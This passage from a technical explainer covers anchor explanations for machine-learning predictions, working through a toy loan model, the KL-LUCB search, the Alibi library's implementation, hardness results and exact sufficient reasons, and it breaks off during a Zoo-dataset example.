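In their 2016 version, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the shortest precise rule instead. Short rules tend to apply widely, because adding a condition can never increase a rule's coverage. But a rule with one rare condition may apply to fewer people than a rule with two common ones.

### How often the rule holds, and how sure we are

The formula contains two probabilities that are easy to mix up. The threshold τ is the minimum precision, meaning the share of altered inputs meeting the rule that must get the same model output as the instance. The 2018 paper uses τ = 0.95, or at least 95%. The method estimates precision from a sample of inputs, so the true precision could be below τ. The accepted risk of this is δ, which makes the confidence 1 − δ.

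Suppose 96 of 100 test inputs get the same output. The estimated precision of 0.96 is above the threshold of 0.95, but a rule with a true precision of 0.94 would do at least this well more than a quarter of the time. If all 100 agree, the evidence is much stronger, since a rule with a precision of 0.95 would produce that result only 0.6% of the time. For a single rule, 59 agreements in a row are enough for 95% confidence that its precision is above 0.95. More testing makes the estimate more certain without changing how often exceptions to the rule occur.

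Sarpong and Commey state the condition with a single probability, requiring the output to stay the same with probability at least 1 − δ. Their δ is the share of exceptions the rule may have, whereas in the 2018 paper δ is the risk of a wrong estimate. Both equal 0.05 at the paper's settings, which makes them easier to confuse.

### The anchor of the loan model

The loan model is small enough to calculate precision exactly, so only the threshold matters. Our applicant has a high income (I), a clean credit history (H) and a long time at the address (C), and the lender approves the loan. The applicant meets eight rules:

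| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.25 | 1 |
| I | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| I and H | 1 | 0.25 |
| I and C | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| H and C | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| I, H and C | 1 | 0.125 |

Half of the applicants with a high income also have a clean history, so "high income" alone has a precision of 0.5. Two rules reach 0.95, and "high income and clean history" has the higher coverage of the two, so it is the anchor.

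Time at the address is not in the anchor, although it has a SHAP score of 2 for the applicant's 74 points. Its SHAP score for the decision is zero, which agrees with the anchor. If the lender raised the cut-off from 50 to 72 points, only an applicant with all three features would qualify, so the anchor would need all three conditions.

Each precision in the table is also the value of v(S) for the decision, because the share of approved applicants among those who meet a rule is the average decision given those features. SHAP and anchors can therefore start from the same eight numbers and use them differently.

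### What a user can infer

If another applicant has a high income and a clean history, the user can expect the lender to approve the loan. Approval is certain in the loan model. With a real model, the user can expect it at least about 95% of the time, as long as new applicants resemble the altered inputs used to test the rule.

The user can't infer what happens to applicants who don't meet the rule. For example, a refused applicant might have a low income and a poor history. "Low income" is an anchor for the refusal, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The lender would still refuse this applicant at a higher income because of the poor history, but the applicant might think that a higher income would get the loan approved.

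An anchor does not rank its conditions. For our approved applicant, income contributes more to the score than credit history, but the rule simply lists both as conditions. The anchor also does not show how far the score is above the cut-off, or how many points the applicant would lose if one value changed.

### Anchors from income, re-arrest and lending data

Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for models made of 400 decision trees. The models predicted income from census data, re-arrest among people released from prison, and whether loans would go bad. Besides the FICO rule for bad loans, their examples were:

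| Data | Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Income | no capital gain or loss; never married | $50,000 or less |
| Income | country is the US; married; works more than 45 hours a week | more than $50,000 |
| Re-arrest | no priors; no prison violations; crime not against property | not re-arrested |
| Re-arrest | male; black; 1 to 5 priors; not married; crime not against property | re-arrested |
| Lending | FICO score from 649 to 699; loan from $5,400 to $10,000 | good loan |

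The lending rule means only that the model nearly always predicts repayment for loans inside the range to borrowers with such FICO scores. It doesn't imply that the model expects a loan of $12,000 to go bad.

Race and gender feature prominently in the re-arrest rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. The second rule is a good reason to suspect this but doesn't prove it, because an anchor can include a condition it doesn't need. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, say that anchors tend to use more variables than necessary. An auditor can check by removing "black" from the rule and measuring its precision again. If the precision drops well below 0.95, the model must give other predictions more often to men of other races who meet the remaining conditions. If the precision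 hardly changes, this rule is not evidence that race affects the prediction.

### Which altered inputs count

A rule's precision depends on how the method fills in the features outside the rule, just as SHAP scores depend on how SHAP fills in withheld features. In the population where income and credit history always match, there are two ways to test the rule "high income":

- Sample applicants who have a high income. They all have a clean history, so the precision is 1.
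- Sample any applicants and overwrite their income with "high". Half of them have a poor history, so the precision is 0.5.

These correspond to the conditional and marginal value functions in SHAP. With matching applicants, "high income", "clean history" and the rule with both conditions are all anchors. All three have a coverage of 0.5 because they apply to the same people, so maximising coverage does not determine which one to report. With overwritten incomes, only a rule that includes both conditions is precise enough.

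The 2018 paper suggests the first method in its formulas, where it calls D(z | A) the conditional distribution when the rule applies. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) explicitly defines it that way, keeping the inputs from D that meet the rule and discarding the rest. But for its experiments on tabular data, the 2018 paper says that the method fixes the predicates and samples "the rest of the row as a whole". The 2016 paper likewise takes whole rows from the dataset, except for the features in the rule. Both descriptions match the second method.

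Alibi, an open-source explanation library from the software company Seldon, also uses the second method. According to *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, the library draws arbitrary rows from the training data and replaces only the columns named in the rule, using values from rows that meet it. It would therefore give "high income" a precision of 0.5. If too few training rows meet the whole rule, the library takes some of the replacement values from rows that meet only part of it. It calculates coverage from the unaltered training rows, so precision and coverage describe different sets of inputs.

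Overwriting can also make a rule look more precise than it is for real applicants. Suppose a different lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Half of the applicants have a high income. None of them has a guarantor, but 4% of all applicants do. An applicant with neither is refused. To test the rule "low income" for this refusal, the code combines a low income with the guarantor status of a random applicant. The lender approves 4% of these combinations, so the precision is 0.96 and the rule passes. But 8% of real applicants with a low income have a guarantor, so the precision among them is 0.92.

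In this example, the rule is right for every low-income applicant except those with a guarantor, for whom it is always wrong. A precision of 0.96 is an average over a group, so it does not mean that each member has a 96% chance of the predicted output.

On real data, the average precision of anchors is mostly as high as promised. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their anchors on rows they had not used to train the models or find the anchors. Across three datasets and three types of model, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and it was below 95% in only two of the nine cases. Coverage varied much more. Anchors for the lending models covered between 17% and 29% of the test rows on average, while those for a neural network trained on the re-arrest data covered 1.1%, or about one person in ninety.

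A different distribution can give a very different picture. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used neural networks that they could translate into logical formulas. They computed anchors for 300 inputs from each of the same three datasets, then estimated precision over all possible combinations of feature values, giving every combination equal weight. The anchor software had reported an average precision of about 0.99. The table shows how far the new estimates differed from the reported ones on average:

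| Data | All combinations | Combinations close to the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Re-arrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

"Close" here means that at most half of the features outside the rule differ from the instance's values. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the software's estimates can be unrealistically high. That is true if a user wants the rule to hold for every combination equally, but many combinations are rare or impossible in practice, and the software estimates precision on inputs built from the training data. The gaps show that an anchor can be much less reliable for inputs unlike the training data, not that the software estimated this precision badly.

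A change in the population can produce a different anchor, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. In the original loan model, "high income" has a precision of 0.5 because half of the applicants have a clean history. If 96% had one, independently of income, "high income" would have a precision of 0.96 and become an anchor on its own. A report of an anchor should therefore name the data used to compute it, as a report of SHAP scores should.

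### Long rules near the decision boundary

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that anchors can get long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary, the line between one output and another. Their example is a married 28-to-37-year-old man with a high-school education and a blue-collar job. The model gives a probability of 0.57 that he earns more than $50,000. The data describe him with twelve features, and his anchor has nine conditions:

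- country is the United States
- capital loss is low
- race is white
- relationship is husband
- married
- age is above 28 and at most 37
- sex is male
- education is high-school graduate
- occupation is blue-collar

Only the type of employer, capital gains and weekly hours are free to vary. Few other people meet such a rule, and it is not much easier to read than the man's whole record. Ribeiro and colleagues reply that users can at least see from its length that the prediction depends on very specific conditions. They add that a LIME explanation may be more useful here, though users may apply it to people for whom it does not hold.

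But the length of a rule is an unreliable measure of distance from the boundary. Suppose the lender in the loan model raises the cut-off to 69 points. An applicant with a high income, a clean history and a short time at the address has 70 points, which is barely enough. The anchor still has just two conditions, because nothing outside the rule can bring the score below 70. Ribeiro and colleagues note that rules can also get long when the predicted output is rare. The model's score or probability is a better measure of how close a decision was.

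### Several anchors for one prediction

The refused applicant with a low income and a poor history has two equally good anchors, "low income" and "poor history", each with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The method reports only one, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that the other exists. Two applicants with identical records could receive different reasons for refusal, both correct.

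With real data, the reported rule can change from one run to the next because the method tests random samples. Amoukou and Brunel found an average of about seven different rules for the same instance in Compas, a dataset of American criminal defendants, and even more when they added a tiny amount of noise to the instance. Fixing the software's random seed makes the result repeatable but hides the other rules that the method could have reported.

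Amoukou and Brunel propose summarising all the alternatives. Their method looks for sets of features that keep the prediction the same with high probability, but would not if any feature were dropped. It reports the fraction of these sets that contain each feature. For the refused applicant, income and history each occur in half of the sets, and time at the address occurs in none. The approved applicant has only one set, which contains both income and history, so each gets a score of 1. A user can see from these scores that the approval depends on both features, while either one is enough for the refusal. Unlike the anchor software, this method estimates how features occur together in the data, so its results can differ from anchors when features are dependent.

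### Anchors that conflict

Two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input. In the guarantor example, "low income" is an anchor for refusal and "has a guarantor" is an anchor for approval. An applicant with a low income and a guarantor meets both rules. The lender approves the loan, but a user who had only the two anchors could not predict that decision.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts possible but unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision. High precision does limit the overlap if we measure it on real inputs that meet each rule. The model gives every input a single output, so any input in the overlap must be an exception to one of the rules. If each rule has a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 20%, its exceptions make up at most 1% of all inputs, and the overlap can't exceed 2%. This limit doesn't apply when precision is measured on overwritten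 rows. Also, someone who collects hundreds of anchors has thousands of pairs that might conflict.

The paper's other reason is that its procedure for choosing a set of anchors to show the user favours rules that cover different inputs. That procedure doesn't help when people request explanations one at a time, as refused applicants do.

More recent experiments suggest that conflicts are common. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reran the 2018 experiments and found conflicting anchors in every case they tested. Random forests had the fewest and logistic regression the most. The result does not show how often a user would encounter a conflict, which also depends on how many inputs fall where the conflicting anchors overlap.

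If a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising the precision threshold. In the guarantor example, raising the threshold to 0.97 resolves the conflict because "low income" no longer passes, and the anchor for the refusal becomes "low income and no guarantor". The new rule has a precision of 1 and can't apply to anyone with a guarantor.

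### Cut points

Conditions on continuous features such as age or income need cut points. Alibi divides each continuous feature into four bins of roughly equal size by default, and a condition can begin or end only at the edge of a bin. If the model's cut-off falls inside a bin, there may be no valid anchor.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $45,000, and the bin edges are $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. An applicant who earns $48,000 gets a loan. The most precise rule available is "income above $30,000", which half of all applicants meet. If incomes are spread evenly between $30,000 and $50,000, only a quarter of the people in that bin get a loan, so the rule's precision is 0.625. Adding conditions on other features wouldn't raise the precision, since the lender ignores them. With an edge at $45,000, the rule "income above $45,000" would have a precision of 1.

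Alibi returns a rule even when none reaches the precision threshold. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction* shows this for a person whom a random forest predicts will earn more than $50,000. The software warns that it could not find a valid anchor, then prints a rule with seven conditions, a precision of 0.71 and a coverage of 0.05. A user who overlooked the warning and the precision could mistake this rule for an anchor.

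Seldon attributes the failure to the small share of high earners in the data, about a quarter, which means that the values that fill in the rest of each row come mostly from low earners. This explains why short rules fail, but a rule that fixed all twelve features at their exact values would have a precision of 1 however few high earners there were. The bins must therefore contribute to the failure, because even a rule that includes every feature lets continuous values vary within their bins.

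Wide bins can also let a rule pass when it is less reliable for some of the people it covers. Suppose a rule requires an income between $30,000 and $50,000. For the fifth of people at the bottom of this range, the output stays the same only 80% of the time, and for everyone else in the range it always does. The average is 0.96, so the rule is an anchor at a threshold of 0.95, even though the people at the bottom are well below that threshold. Amoukou and Brunel avoid this by requiring a rule to meet the chosen probability at every point in the range, and their method finds the ends of the range without using bins.

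### The threshold

The threshold of 0.95 is a convention, and a different value can change the explanation. In the loan model, any threshold above 0.5 gives the approved applicant the same anchor. At 0.5, "high income" or "clean history" alone is enough. At 0.25, the rule with no conditions passes, because the lender approves a quarter of all applicants. In general, a higher threshold allows fewer exceptions but tends to produce longer rules that apply to fewer people.

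The same threshold can also be hard to meet for one output and trivial for another. If a lender refused 96% of all applicants, the rule with no conditions would have a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 1. This empty rule would be the anchor for every refusal at the usual threshold, although it contains no information about any individual applicant. Reporting its precision next to that of the anchor shows how much the anchor's conditions add. The two conditions for our approved applicant raise precision from 0.25 to 1, whereas no set of conditions could raise it by more than 0.04 for an applicant refused by the stricter lender.

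## How an anchor is found and what the search costs

The loan applicant's anchor came from a table of all eight possible rules and their exact precision. If each of n features offers one condition, an instance meets 2ⁿ rules, which is 4,096 for the twelve features of the income data. With a real model, the search also has to estimate each rule's precision by calling the model. At 1,000 calls per rule, checking all 4,096 rules would take about four million calls to explain one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore build only a small fraction of the rules and use most of their calls on those that are hard to tell apart.

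### Building a rule one condition at a time

The simplest version of the search is greedy. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input. In each round, it forms candidate rules by adding one unused condition at a time to the current rule, and keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision. It stops when a rule passes the precision threshold.

For the approved applicant, the candidates in the first round are "high income" and "clean history", each with a precision of 0.5, and "long at address", with 0.25. Suppose the search keeps "high income". In the second round, adding "clean history" raises precision to 1, while adding "long at address" leaves it at 0.5. The search finds the anchor after building five candidates. With twelve features it would build at most 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 candidates, and with 100 features at most 5,050.

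The greedy search works only if each of the right conditions raises precision when it is added. Suppose a model has 100 independent yes/no features, each as likely to be 0 as 1, and approves an applicant whenever the first two features match. If both are 1, a rule with these two conditions has a precision of 1. But either condition alone has a precision of 0.5, and so does every irrelevant condition. The search therefore adds conditions at random until it picks one of the two that matter, and then finds the other in the next round. On average, the final rule has about 35 conditions instead of two. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) object more generally that for some models with two-condition explanations, the greedy search returns rules that include a large share of all the features.

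Adding a condition to a rule can lower its precision. Yu and colleagues describe precision as gradually rising as the rule grows, which is usual but not guaranteed. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 unless exactly two of its three features are 1. For an instance in which all three are 1, the empty rule has a precision of 0.625, every rule with one or two conditions has 0.5, and the full rule has 1. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that removing conditions one by one can miss a shorter rule that meets the precision threshold. At a threshold of 0.625, removing any single condition from the full rule makes its precision too low, but the empty rule meets the threshold.

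### Choosing between candidates

Testing every candidate rule equally often would waste model calls on the poor ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each rule is an arm, and a pull is one model call on an altered input that meets the rule. The pull succeeds if the output is the same as for the original instance. The aim is to identify the best arm with as few pulls as possible.

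They use an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, introduced. It keeps a confidence interval for the precision of each candidate. If a share p of N tests gave the same output, the interval contains every value q for which

N · d(p, q) ≤ β, where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. It is zero when q equals p and grows as the observed share becomes less consistent with a true precision of q. The number β sets the level of caution. Seldon's Alibi library calculates it as ln(m) + ln(ln(m)), where m = 405.5 · K · t^1.1 / δ, K is the number of candidates, t is the round of testing and δ is the accepted risk of error.

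These intervals are narrow near 1, where a good rule's precision lies. If all of a candidate's first 100 tests agree and β is 12.4, the lower bound is 0.88. A standard interval, whose half-width of √(β/2N) doesn't depend on the observed share, would give a lower bound of 0.75.

In each round, KL-LUCB picks a leader, the candidate with the highest observed share, and a rival, the candidate with the highest upper bound among the rest. The rival may not have the second-highest share, since a candidate with few tests has a wide interval. The algorithm tests both again and stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε.

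Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, kept the output the same in 90, 80 and 50 of their first 100 tests, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The leader is A. The upper bounds of B and C are 0.945 and 0.734, so B is the rival. If further batches of 100 tests give the same shares, the search goes as follows:

| Tests of A and of B | Lower bound of A | Upper bound of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.692 | 0.945 | 0.253 |
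| 200 | 0.758 | 0.917 | 0.159 |
| 300 | 0.786 | 0.901 | 0.115 |
| 400 | 0.802 | 0.891 | 0.089 |

The algorithm chooses A after 900 calls, of which only 100 went to C.

### The beam search and the final test

A greedy search can't undo a poor choice, and it doesn't directly optimize coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the B most precise candidates in each round and extends all of them. A version of KL-LUCB picks the best B candidates instead of the best one.

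When a candidate passes the final test for precision, the search stores it as the best anchor so far and continues looking for one with higher coverage. It then discards any candidate whose coverage is no higher than the stored anchor's. Extra conditions can only reduce coverage, so if the stored anchor covers 20% of inputs, a candidate that covers 15% cannot lead to a better one. The search ends when no candidates remain.

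In the final check, the search accepts a candidate rule as an anchor if its lower bound is above the threshold τ and rejects it if its upper bound is below τ. Otherwise it keeps testing until one of these is true. For this check, Alibi's greedy search uses a smaller β of ln(1/δ), or about 3. At τ = 0.95, a rule that never fails passes after 59 tests, but a rule that holds in 96% of its tests needs about 2,700.

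Alibi avoids most of this testing by relaxing the acceptance criterion. It accepts a rule once the observed share is at least 0.95 and the lower bound is above 0.90, which takes only about 120 tests for a share of 96%. The user can therefore be confident only that the precision is above 0.90, not above 0.95 as the definition of an anchor requires.

For all the examples in their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used a beam of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05. They report that each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but did not study how sensitive the results are to these settings. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*, Alibi has the same defaults for tolerance and δ but a default beam of 1, so it runs the greedy search, with the weakness described above, unless the user raises the beam.

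Alibi also saves model calls by counting a test input drawn for a shorter rule towards a longer rule too, if the input meets both. This is harmless when features are independent, but it distorts the early estimates in the population where income and credit history always match. The first 100 test inputs are unaltered rows, and every high-income applicant among them has a clean history, so the estimated precision of "high income" starts at 1. The estimate falls towards 0.5 only as the program adds rows with overwritten incomes.

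### What each step guarantees

If A* is the most precise candidate in a round and A is the one that KL-LUCB chooses, then

P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With the 2018 settings, the chosen candidate is at most 0.1 less precise than the best one, with 95% confidence. When the search keeps a beam of B candidates, the least precise of them is at most 0.1 less precise than the least precise of the true best B, with the same confidence. The final test separately guarantees that the reported rule's precision is at least τ.

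The final rule may not be the best one overall, because the guarantee for each round covers only the candidates in that round. Those candidates all extend rules kept earlier, and the search never compares them with rules it did not build. The risks also add up across rounds. Over five rounds, the chance that at least one choice falls outside the tolerance could be as high as 25%.

In the example with 100 features, the greedy search meets its guarantee in every round because the irrelevant conditions are tied for the highest precision, yet it returns an anchor with about 33 unnecessary conditions. A beam of 10 helps, but it has only a 19% chance of keeping at least one of the two relevant conditions in the first round.

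*The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) describes the anchor search as a set of heuristics without provable performance guarantees. That is true for the rule's length and coverage, but the search does have a provable guarantee for precision.

### When the search is slow or unstable

Closely matched candidates take the most calls. If A and B in the example above both had an observed share of 85%, KL-LUCB would need about 1,700 tests of each instead of 400. With dozens of such candidates, one round could take tens of thousands of calls.

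A better algorithm could not remove this cost. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) gives a lower bound on the number of tests that any method needs to find the best arm with a chosen confidence. For two candidates with precisions p and q, in the form given by Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, the average number of tests is at least

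[ 1/d(p, q) + 1/d(q, p) ] · ln(1 / 2.4δ)

With no tolerance and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 106 tests for precisions of 0.9 and 0.8, but about 8,000 for 0.9 and 0.89. For near-ties, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising the tolerance or δ, or capping the number of samples. Each of these saves calls but makes the choice less certain.

With more features, each round has more candidates and the rules may need more rounds. A beam of 10 can multiply the number of candidates by almost ten. Rare outputs also tend to lengthen the search, because the empty rule starts with a very low precision. Suppose a model gives an output to 1% of inputs, and a relevant condition raises this share to 5% while an irrelevant one leaves it at 1%. The difference of 0.04 is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the search can choose either condition without violating the guarantee. The relevant condition will usually still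 have the higher observed share, but the stated 95% confidence does not cover that choice.

The tolerance also helps explain why Amoukou and Brunel got different rules from repeated runs on the same instance. If two conditions have precisions of 0.90 and 0.88, the search may stop before establishing which is higher and pick one by chance. Every condition added later depends on that choice. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 would make these chance picks rarer, but separating near-tied candidates would take roughly a hundred times as many tests.

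Sometimes more testing can't help because several rules are equally good. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official implementation is not designed to output the best anchor. For easy predictions, several rules may qualify, and the program picks one at random. They also note that by default the implementation looks for the shortest rule instead of maximising coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation.

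For the refused loan applicant, "low income" and "poor history" are equally good anchors. Every test of either rule results in a refusal, so Alibi's code breaks the tie by the order of the candidates. Reordering the data's columns could therefore change the reason the applicant receives, even with a fixed random seed.

### Reusing earlier rules

Yu and colleagues speed up the search by starting it from a rule found for an earlier, similar input. During an ordinary search, their method stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8, which is general enough to use for other inputs. For a new input, it looks up the most similar stored input. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input, then adds conditions until the rule's precision reaches the threshold of 0.95. If no stored input is similar enough, it runs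 the full search and stores the result.

They compared the average time per explanation on six models:

| Task and model | Original search | With stored rules | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |
| Film reviews, random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× | 32% |
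| Film reviews, Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× | 47% |

The gain is largest for Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, because each call to it is slow. For most of the other models, the search becomes about twice as fast. In further tests on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the speed-ups were 4.56× and 2.91× on two text datasets.

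The rules get slightly worse. For Llama 3, average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma, coverage on one dataset fell from 0.17 to 0.13, nearly a quarter, though Yu and colleagues call the losses on Gemma modest. A stored rule can contain conditions that the new input doesn't need, and the method then has to add others to reach the threshold. The explanation also depends on which inputs the system explained earlier, so two lenders with the same model could give the same applicant different rules.

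The timings are not directly comparable with those from 2018 because Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the default, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. Under the usual definition, a δ of 0.6 means only 40% confidence that a rule is precise enough. With Alibi's greedy test but without its relaxation, a rule that never fails would pass after 10 tests at a δ of 0.6, compared with 59 at 0.05. Both searches used the same δ, so the comparison is fair at 0.6, but the speed-ups could differ at 0.05.

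### Why no fast method can promise the shortest rule

The shortcomings of the greedy search come partly from the problem itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied yes/no models written as logic circuits, with independent features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Here, a rule with k conditions covers 1/2ᵏ of all inputs, so among rules that are precise enough, the shortest has the highest coverage.

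Deciding whether some rule with at most k conditions reaches a required precision is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, for any required precision from 0.5 up to but not including 1. This class has been described as beyond the scope of conventional computing. The problem is hard because there are exponentially many sets of features to search, and checking even one set exactly means counting how many of the matching inputs receive the same output.

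Sampling can replace the counting needed to check a rule's precision, except when the precision is extremely close to the threshold. Finding a short rule remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a rule within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed number above zero. A rule that lists every feature is already within a factor of d, so this leaves almost no room for a useful guarantee. Marginal SHAP scores are easier to approximate, because random feature orders give good estimates for any yes/no model.

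For a decision tree, a rule's precision is quick to calculate exactly under the same assumptions, by adding up the leaves that matching inputs can reach. But Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest rule unless P = NP, whatever the required precision. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that finding a rule close to the shortest is as hard for trees as for circuits.

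Arenas and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, a rule for which no smaller subset of its conditions is precise enough. When the rule must hold without exception, finding one for a decision tree is easy. An algorithm can start with every condition and drop them one at a time as long as the rule still holds. When exceptions are allowed, the problem is hard because precision can fall and then rise again as conditions are removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) therefore also describes a search for locally minimal rules, from which no single condition can be removed without making the rule too imprecise. In the three-feature example, the full rule is locally minimal at a threshold of 0.625 even though the empty rule is precise enough.

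Dropping conditions one at a time does work for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive output into a negative one. The lender's decision is monotone. Starting from the approved applicant's full rule, we can drop time at the address without losing precision, but then dropping either income or history reduces precision to 0.5, so the search stops with those two conditions as the anchor. Arenas and colleagues also give a fast method for finding the shortest rule when any branch of the tree shares only a few features with the rest. For other trees, they translated the problem into logical formulas and found that SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a formula true, could handle practical cases.

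### A search with a proven limit on calls

Blanc and colleagues avoid these hardness results by relaxing the problem in two ways. They allow their algorithm to fail on a small share of instances, and they compare the length of its rules with the average length of the model's shortest exact rules rather than with the shortest rule for the given instance. On the other instances, the algorithm returns a rule whose length is at most polynomial in this average, the inverse of the allowed error and the inverse of the allowed failure rate. The length does not depend on the total number of features, and the number of model calls grows only polynomially with that total.

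The main change is that the algorithm chooses the next condition by stability rather than precision. It fixes the feature that makes the output most stable when the other features change at random. Suppose each feature has a 10% chance of flipping in the model that approves applicants whose first two features match. The decision then changes 18% of the time. Fixing an irrelevant feature leaves this at 18%, but fixing either relevant feature reduces it to 10%. The algorithm can therefore find a relevant feature in the first round, where precision gives the greedy search no information.

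Repeating this choice traces one path through a decision tree that approximates the whole model. The algorithm never builds the tree, which might be far too large. All the rules it returns are paths through the same tree, so they can't conflict as separately computed anchors can, as long as the tree predicts the same output as the model at the end of each path. The proof covers only yes/no features that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Lending data rarely meet these conditions, and a polynomial limit can still allow a very large number of calls.

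## Sufficient reasons that hold for every possible input

An exact sufficient reason, unlike an anchor, allows no exceptions. Sampling is enough to test an anchor, but it can't show that a rule never fails, except in the smallest models. A program has to prove this from the model's trees or weights, so exact sufficient reasons are not available for a black box.

### The definition

Let x be the instance, f the model and S a set of features. The set S is sufficient if

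for every possible input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the definition also requires minimality. S is an exact sufficient reason if it is sufficient and removing any one feature makes it insufficient.

The approved applicant in the loan model has one exact sufficient reason, a high income together with a clean history. The refused applicant with a low income and a poor history has two, "low income" and "poor history". These rules are also the applicants' anchors, because in such a small model the only rules that reach 95% precision also reach 100%. An exact sufficient reason has a precision of 1 under every perturbation distribution, so it remains valid if the population changes.

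A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. Suppose a different lender approves anyone with a high income, and also anyone with both a clean history and a long time at the address. An applicant with all three has two exact sufficient reasons, one with a single condition and one with two. Both are minimal because removing any condition from either would make it insufficient.

### What would have to change

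A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the output if their values change with the others fixed. In symbols, Y is such a set if some input z has zᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside Y and f(z) ≠ f(x), and no proper subset of Y allows this. The approved applicant has two contrastive explanations, {income} and {history}, because losing either one leads to a refusal. The refused applicant has only {income, history}, because both would have to improve.

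Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If it missed one, all of that explanation's features could vary, and the output could change. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some input matches the instance on that set but gets a different output. The features on which the two differ must include a contrastive explanation that the set misses. The exact sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every exact sufficient reason. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this link from a known result about contradictory sets of constraints. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards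 Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, trace it to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one exact sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues note that a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in at least one contrastive explanation. Time at the address is irrelevant to the decisions on both applicants. It would be relevant if the output being explained were the approved applicant's score of 74 rather than the decision, because only an applicant with all three features gets that score.

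When a feature has more than two values, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the features it lists will alter the prediction, not that every change will. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) addresses this with explanations that name both the new values and the old values that must stay. For example, the refused applicant has a low income, a clean history and a long time at the address. The lender will approve the loan if the applicant gets a high income and keeps the clean history, regardless of time at the address.

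### A pit viper and a toad

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) shows how an anchor can fail on a model small enough to print. The model was trained on the Zoo dataset, which describes animals by 17 features and labels each with one of seven classes. It scores each class using a single yes/no test and predicts the class with the highest score.

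| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

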